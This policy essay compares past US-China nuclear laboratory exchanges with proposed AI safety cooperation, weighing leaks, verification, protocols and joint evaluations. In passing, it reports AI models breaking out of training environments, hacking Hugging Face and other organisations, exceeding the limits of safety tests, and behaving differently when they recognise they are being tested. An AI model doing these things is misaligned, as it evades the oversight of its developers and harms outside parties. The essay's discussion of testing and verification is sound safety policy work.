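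The committee's complaint that the laboratories were careless about security had more support. The Congressional Research Service's *China* reports that the president's intelligence advisers called the Energy Department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" in June 1999, and that Congress then voted to create a separate nuclear security agency inside it.

US intelligence agencies were more cautious about the thefts. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), they found that China had obtained classified information by espionage, and that this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons. But China had also learned from foreign scientists, publications, leaks and its own research, and the agencies couldn't determine how much each had contributed.

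Outside experts led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed this assessment and agreed with it. They asked for a separate study of American contacts with Chinese and Russian weapons specialists in the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), and warned against losing the value of these contacts out of concern for secrecy. The Cox committee had complained that the government had never properly weighed the risks of such exchanges against the benefits. Panofsky pointed out in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee hadn't tried to weigh them either.

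China very probably did steal American nuclear secrets, then, but the public evidence doesn't show that it did so through the exchange.

### How the Chinese exchange ended

China took the first formal steps to end the programme. In February 1999, after the committee's first conclusions became public, Chinese institutes postponed joint work on monitoring the nuclear test ban. The foreign ministry's arms control chief cancelled a visit to Sandia because he thought the presence of a Chinese official at a weapons laboratory would add to the anger.

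American politics then made it very difficult to revive the exchange. In March 1999 Los Alamos fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist whom investigators suspected of spying for China. He later spent months in solitary confinement. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Hecker defends the exchange but calls Lee's security violations egregious.

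Attempts to restart the exchange under President George W. Bush failed largely because the Chinese general in charge wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial, and Bush's officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". CAEP's leaders also resented the Cox Report, because many people in China believed it and concluded that the country's weapons pioneers had merely copied the Americans.

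CAEP kept working with Russia's weapons institutes after the American exchange ended. From what Hecker could find in Russian publications, their joint work concentrated on science relevant to weapons and paid little attention to securing nuclear material. The US therefore lost a source of information about CAEP without isolating it.

Hecker's account also supports a different objection to such exchanges. He thinks Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories did science, such as how they checked computer models against experiments. CAEP later rebuilt itself along similar lines. Much of this knowledge probably came from Chinese scientists who had trained in the US, not from a few workshops. But it was valuable, and rules about classified documents couldn't have stopped it from reaching China.

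### Which conditions hold for AI testing

Writers on AI policy disagree about how far nuclear experience applies. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that, with enough preparation, verifying compliance with an AI treaty would be no harder than problems that nuclear inspectors have already solved. It mainly considers AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, also draws lessons from nuclear history but rejects a close parallel, because warheads are physical objects that inspectors can count, while AI consists largely of ideas and software. Both works are about arms control, which demands more than a laboratory exchange because each side has to prove that it isn't cheating.

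AI testing involves few objects that inspectors can count. A guard can count containers of plutonium and notice that one is gone, but someone can copy a model's weights or a list of test questions and leave the original in place, so counting wouldn't reveal the copying. Inspectors could count chips, as Baker suggests, but they wouldn't learn from that whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The partners could at least confirm that they hold identical copies of a public model, run the same test on it and compare scores.

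**A narrow shared task** is possible in AI but harder to find. Better locks on a plutonium store don't make a warhead more powerful, and a common format for reporting AI incidents is harmless in the same way. But armies can also use tests of an AI system's reliability, as the PLA's purchases suggest. The closest nuclear equivalent to these tests may be work on the safety of the weapons themselves, which the State Department kept out of the exchange with China.

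**The lines around secret knowledge** are less clear in AI too. The nuclear laboratories had decades of classification rules, fenced areas and staff with security clearances, and an American scientist still revealed too much through an analogy. In AI, private companies own much of the sensitive knowledge, and a test question can be dangerous without being a government secret. China's nuclear testers knew exactly why they were refusing to share seismic data, whereas a scientist at Shanghai AI Lab might have to guess whether a test result counted as a "work secret".

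**Government authorisation** should be the easiest condition to recreate, because it requires a political decision and no new technology. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 shows that the two governments can approve a narrow arrangement on AI. But neither has publicly told its laboratories to exchange tests, whereas in 1994 Einhorn told the weapons laboratories by letter to make contact. Authorisation also did not protect the nuclear exchange, which collapsed within weeks of the accusations even though officials had approved every topic.

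China had carried out only about 45 nuclear tests by 1996 and had far more to learn from the American laboratories than to teach them. Its AI laboratories are much closer to the American ones in skill, so in this respect an AI exchange would be more like the Russian programme. American testers could learn more from the Chinese laboratories, which could also put what they learned to use more quickly.

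In 2014 Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear policy, called for the laboratory exchanges to resume, starting with "less sensitive activities that are identified as mutually beneficial", according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). The Qiushi essay of November 2026 proposes a similar order for AI. Starting with less sensitive work succeeded for nuclear material because even basic cooperation gave each side access to rooms and people it couldn't otherwise reach. In AI, each side can often run the least sensitive tests alone, so starting with them would build trust but might teach the two sides little about each other's most dangerous systems.

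## Arguments for and against working with the institutes

Supporters and critics of working with China's state institutes disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the May 2026 summit, McGuire argues that Beijing treats AI safety talks as a way to get American technology. McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, still supports a narrow dialogue on safety. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls for technical exchanges but would have American officials walk away if China only wanted to trade safety measures for chips. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a Chinese partner would learn that it couldn't work out alone, and whether it would use that knowledge to make AI safer.

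### The case for engagement

An AI accident in one country can do damage in another. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Google's Gemini also went beyond the limits of their safety tests. Writing for Tsinghua CISS in September 2026, Xiao Qian argued that the two leading AI powers should now ask only where to cooperate, not whether to.

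The argument also assumes that working with China would make such accidents less likely. McGuire accepts that a terrorist with an AI-designed biological weapon could threaten both countries, but he thinks Beijing cares more about falling further behind the US and so won't accept limits that slow it down. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute gives the best reply in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. After Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April 2026, Beijing began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves and leave Chinese networks exposed. That gives China a selfish reason to want rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis, though a weaker reason to hold back its own models.

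Supporters also point out that China has few capable safety bodies outside the state. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that the US didn't need to wait for an official Chinese safety institute, because several institutions were already doing similar work and some of their key staff worried about the same global risks. Concordia AI is independent of the state but small. Companies test their own models, but they have commercial reasons to play down bad results, and the intelligence law binds them too. This lack of alternatives is a good reason to talk to the institutes, since foreigners would otherwise hear from few of the people who test Chinese models, but it doesn't make it safe to send them anything secret.

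Talks can also reveal what the other side knows. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said dialogue shows Americans where Chinese AI is going and what has failed (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Sheehan thinks conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even without trust. But a scientist can understand a danger that his government ignores. Chu also spoke of learning how to exploit Chinese vulnerabilities, which gives the Chinese a good reason to be guarded.

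Finally, much safety knowledge may have little military value. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) points out that Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information. As a rough test, Sheehan suggests that if a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, the US would probably want even its adversaries to use it. But nobody can measure the two gains on one scale. A 2 per cent gain in capability could matter a great deal in hacking but hardly at all in translation.

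### The case against

Some safety tests can help a developer build the capability they measure. RAND's example is a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, which a developer could also use to train a model to carry them out. Even without the questions, the developer could use a reliable score to check whether its attempts were working. Testers also have to get the best performance out of a model, and their methods for doing so can be useful in themselves. Asking early language models to "think step by step", for instance, greatly improved their results on many tasks. The usual reply is that partners can discuss the general approach and keep the questions and methods private. This reduces the risk, but it also removes much of what makes the exchange useful to the partner.

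One objection to working with the institutes is that more reliable models are also more useful to armies. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which let people drive faster. American officials once refused to give Pakistan permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because they feared that it would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. Whether this objection applies to China depends on what the PLA would do without help. If it would wait for reliable AI before using it in weapons, better safety methods would let it do so sooner, but if it would use unreliable AI anyway, they would make an accidental clash less likely. The PLA's contracts for reliability tools show that it cares about the problem, but not whether it would wait.

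RAND partly accepts the objection that Chinese researchers will discover the same methods anyway, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. McGuire estimated the American lead at eight months and thought tighter export controls could stretch it to 18 or 24. These estimates concern the abilities of the best models, though, and a lead in safety methods could be longer or shorter.

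Other critics expect information to flow only towards China. In 2006, China agreed to build its nuclear energy programme around a reactor from the American company Westinghouse. Over the next decade, groups tied to the Chinese government stole the company's designs, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic describe this case in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024) and conclude that cooperation "should be earned, not assumed". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that AI talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours diplomacy, accepts that many Chinese scientists are sincere about international exchange, but finds that the state increasingly judges cooperation by what it adds to China's abilities and leverage.

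The Westinghouse case is a fair warning about joint industrial projects but a poor guide to safety talks, because a reactor design is a valuable commercial secret and a common form for reporting accidents is not. McGuire's own examples of Chinese theft are chip smuggling and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Neither depends on safety talks, so refusing to talk wouldn't stop them.

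The US could also learn from China about incident reporting. By January 2025, China had three AI regulations that required some form of it, while Americans were still discussing how to do it. If the Chinese side offered nothing new after several meetings, the Americans could end the talks.

The institutes may also have too little influence to justify the drawbacks of working with them. Research ties have survived the collapse of cooperation between governments but have had limited effect on policy, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, doubts that any safeguard the US can't verify or enforce will restrain China. But sending officials without scientists can be just as unproductive. McGuire recalls that at the Geneva talks in 2024, American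 technical experts described shared dangers while Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. Scientists from the institutes might at least have discussed the dangers. Their lack of authority is a reason to limit the drawbacks of contact, but not to avoid contact altogether.

### Does partnership lend the institutes legitimacy?

Critics of Zhejiang Lab and SAIRI object that foreign partners lend them prestige even when the joint work is harmless. How serious this objection is depends on who notices the partnership and what the institutes gain from it.

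Other foreign universities are probably the most important audience, because a university that sees MIT or Oxford among a laboratory's co-authors may check the laboratory less carefully. SAIRI's papers acknowledge the US National Science Foundation 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once. Readers could take this as official approval, but Chinese laboratories rarely receive such grants directly, and the money probably went to their American co-authors.

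Foreign recognition may also help a laboratory's director ask the Chinese officials who fund it for more money. A Uyghur watched by the police who sees a British university team up with a laboratory that works on tracking people might reasonably conclude that the university doesn't care about that surveillance.

Zhejiang Lab would have much of this standing anyway. It has more than a billion dollars from its province, and its director sits on the UN's scientific panel, so one more workshop abroad would add very little. But a formal partnership on gait recognition would give it expertise and a British university's name, and it couldn't get that name at home. The legitimacy argument is therefore strong against formal partnerships with Zhejiang Lab or SAIRI, especially on surveillance technology, but much weaker against inviting Shanghai AI Lab's testers to a conference with many other institutions.

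Partnership might also make Western institutions reluctant to criticise. The Human Rights Foundation reports that only two of about 30 major AI ethics centres publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI between 2020 and 2025. But the foundation's announcement doesn't compare centres at universities with Chinese partners to centres at universities without them, and centres may stay silent for many other reasons.

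Foreign institutes also need to be careful about which Chinese standards they endorse. Under one standard, developers are to check 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 per cent contain "illegal and negative" information. In practice this restricts material that the Party finds politically inconvenient, according to War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy. A foreign institute that endorsed the whole standard as good safety practice would also be endorsing censorship. It could avoid this by naming the tests it supports, such as those that check whether a model will help with cyberattacks.

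### Western laboratories also do defence work

Defenders of the Chinese institutes can point out that American developers and British testers work with their own armed forces. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon engaged Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 to develop AI for national security missions. The Pentagon also wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). A safety tester would normally worry about a model that rarely refuses.

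The UK AI Security Institute also has defence links. The government told Parliament that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, and with the wider national security community. According to Markson (2024), *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*, the institute is also a partner in a national laboratory for AI security alongside GCHQ, Britain's electronic spy agency. Some Western critics dislike these links too. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* warns that using the most advanced models in defence carries serious security risks.

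The comparison with the British institute is a good argument against treating defence work as proof that an institute's interest in safety is insincere, because the British institute would then have to be judged insincere too. A Chinese laboratory that sends the British institute a hacking test should also expect British defence scientists to see it, so Chinese caution about sharing is as reasonable as Western caution.

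Outsiders can find out more about American defence work, however. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how the news site The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's records on the four companies and got them. Chinese procurement notices reveal a good deal, but a journalist in Beijing could hardly sue the PLA for the rest. American developers can also break with the military. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. Anthropic continued to release leading models during this time. A state institute whose leaders depend on the Party would find such a break much harder.

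Above all, the comparison doesn't address the concern that helping the PLA means helping an army the US might have to fight. An American official can hold that concern without objecting to defence work in general, and a Chinese official can object to helping the Pentagon for the same reason.

### Which technical work is safest to share?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses joint work against four risks: it might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do deliberate harm. In the paper's analysis, verification methods and shared protocols are easier to work on together than infrastructure or evaluations, though neither of those is ruled out. The table summarizes the analysis.

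| Area | What partners would share | Main danger | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims about chips, data or training | Inspectors learn about a data centre's defences, or a partner plants a backdoor | Develop the method openly and reward people who find flaws |
| Protocols | Definitions, risk thresholds and reporting formats | A government steers the standard to suit its own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
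| Infrastructure | Software and computers for safety research | A partner uses the computers to build dangerous systems | Share general testing software, not computers |
| Evaluations | Test questions, scoring methods and access to models | A partner learns how to draw out dangerous abilities | Choose less sensitive subjects and hide the questions |

Verification is a relatively safe area for cooperation because it usually means checking a claim someone has already made, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Such checks rarely improve the model. They could also remove an important obstacle to agreements, since McGuire and Harding both object that China's promises can't be verified.

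Researchers have proposed many methods since then, but most are a long way from use in a treaty. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data entering and leaving a data centre, so that neither country has to trust the other's chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods and ranks them informally by their benefits and drawbacks, including loss of privacy. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines where enforcement fails as the computing power needed for a violation falls. It covers keeping developers inside the control system, stopping them from acquiring more chips, and finding hidden chips.

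These methods mostly check the hardware or the research, not whether a finished model is dangerous. Nuclear inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by measuring neutrons, but there is no comparable instrument for AI, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). McGuire is therefore right to doubt that anyone could verify a broad agreement today. The lack of such an instrument is also a good reason for American and Chinese researchers to work on verification together, because each government is more likely to trust a method its own scientists helped design.

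**Protocols** need even less secret information. The two countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, how to describe it and which incidents to report at once, all of which their new incident channel needs. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compared more than 40 government and company documents and found areas of overlap that the countries could start from. The main difficulty is political. A government may push for definitions that favour its companies or treat criticism of the state as a safety problem, though agreeing to a bad definition wouldn't reveal any secrets.

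Joint evaluations could be harmless or very dangerous, depending on what is tested. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. That would reveal no military secrets, but American and Chinese testers already disagree about political content. Tests of basic reliability might be easier, such as whether a model invents medical facts or works equally well in English and Chinese. The partners could also study testing itself. Some models now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so Bengio and colleagues want tests that are harder for a model to detect. Both countries have this problem, and they could discuss it without revealing any test questions about weapons.

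Bucknall and colleagues rank kinds of joint work by risk, but they reason from examples and don't measure how often such work leaks. They leave the benefits of each kind for others to study, so their ranking doesn't show which kinds are worth doing.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation can combine the risks and benefits. **The numbers below are invented** to illustrate the reasoning. If preventing a serious AI accident is worth 100 points, the expected benefit of sharing material is 100 multiplied by the chance that it prevents one. The expected harm is the chance that the material reaches someone who would misuse it, multiplied by the extra harm that person could do.

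| | Published protocol | Unpublished dangerous-capability test | Same test, kept at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of preventing an accident | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Expected benefit | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Chance of reaching a misuser | 100% | 30% | 5% |
| Extra harm if it does | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected cost | 0.5 | 30 | 5 |
| Net result | +1.5 | −20 | +1 |

The protocol has only a small chance of preventing an accident, but sharing it is still worthwhile. The calculation assumes that the PLA will read it, so distrust of the partner doesn't change the result. Sharing would stop being worthwhile only if explaining the protocol did more than 2 points of extra harm, for instance because the experts revealed unpublished methods in conversation.

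Whether sharing the dangerous test is worthwhile depends on the chance of a leak. At 30 per cent, the expected harm is three times the benefit, and sharing becomes worthwhile only below 10 per cent. Such a low figure would be hard to defend for a file stored in China, where the intelligence services can ask for it. In the last column, the foreign institute keeps the questions on its own computers, tests the Chinese model there and sends back only the scores. The partner learns less, which reduces the benefit, but the risk falls further. The result of +1 is too small to rely on, since it would become negative if the chance of a leak rose from 5 to 7 per cent.

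If the PLA could write an equally good test within a few months, the leak would do less harm than the table assumes. But the Chinese institute could probably write that test as well, so sharing it would also bring less benefit. A critic who thinks the institutes are far behind should therefore expect both more benefit and more danger from sharing than a supporter who thinks they are nearly level.

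### Middle courses

The simplest compromise is to share only published material. This avoids most licence problems and gives the PLA little it couldn't already read. But the most dangerous tests can't be published, and developers could train their models on any published questions, which would make the scores meaningless. Published work is enough to agree on common methods, but not to warn a partner about a dangerous, unfixed flaw.

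**Third countries** can bring together people who might not meet otherwise. Singapore hosted a second conference on AI safety research on 18 and 19 May 2026. Bengio and colleagues' report of the conference lists contributors from CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, as well as the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It lists nobody from CAISI. The participants agreed on research priorities and published them, which didn't require exchanging secret tests. A host can offer a neutral venue and take some of the political blame, but it can't stop a Chinese participant from reporting home, and US licence rules still apply there.

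Intermediaries that are not on any US list can help organise work with the institutes. Concordia AI supplied one of the lead writers and part of the secretariat for the Singapore report. Such an intermediary can explain each side's concerns to the other and find wording that both accept. It is much less suitable for passing on secret material. Chinese law applies to it too, and an American who knows that a file is going on to BAAI can't avoid the licence requirement by sending it through Concordia. Developers may refuse Chinese partners even when the lists allow them. Semafor reported that Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos.

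Government-led channels are best for anything sensitive, because officials can decide what to share and accept responsibility for the risk. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes regular exchanges of testing and safety practices, with no bargaining and no discussion of chip controls or Chinese access to American models. Each delegation should include senior officials and technical experts, to avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks. The Chinese delegation could take its experts from CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab, and ministry officials would then be present to act on what they learned.

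A dispute over trade or Taiwan can easily disrupt such a channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need "a habit of talking", which meetings held only around presidential summits are unlikely to create. Track II meetings can keep some contact going in the meantime. The talks between Tsinghua and Brookings have also produced papers by members of both delegations, including Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, and officials can read these papers even when they aren't speaking to each other.
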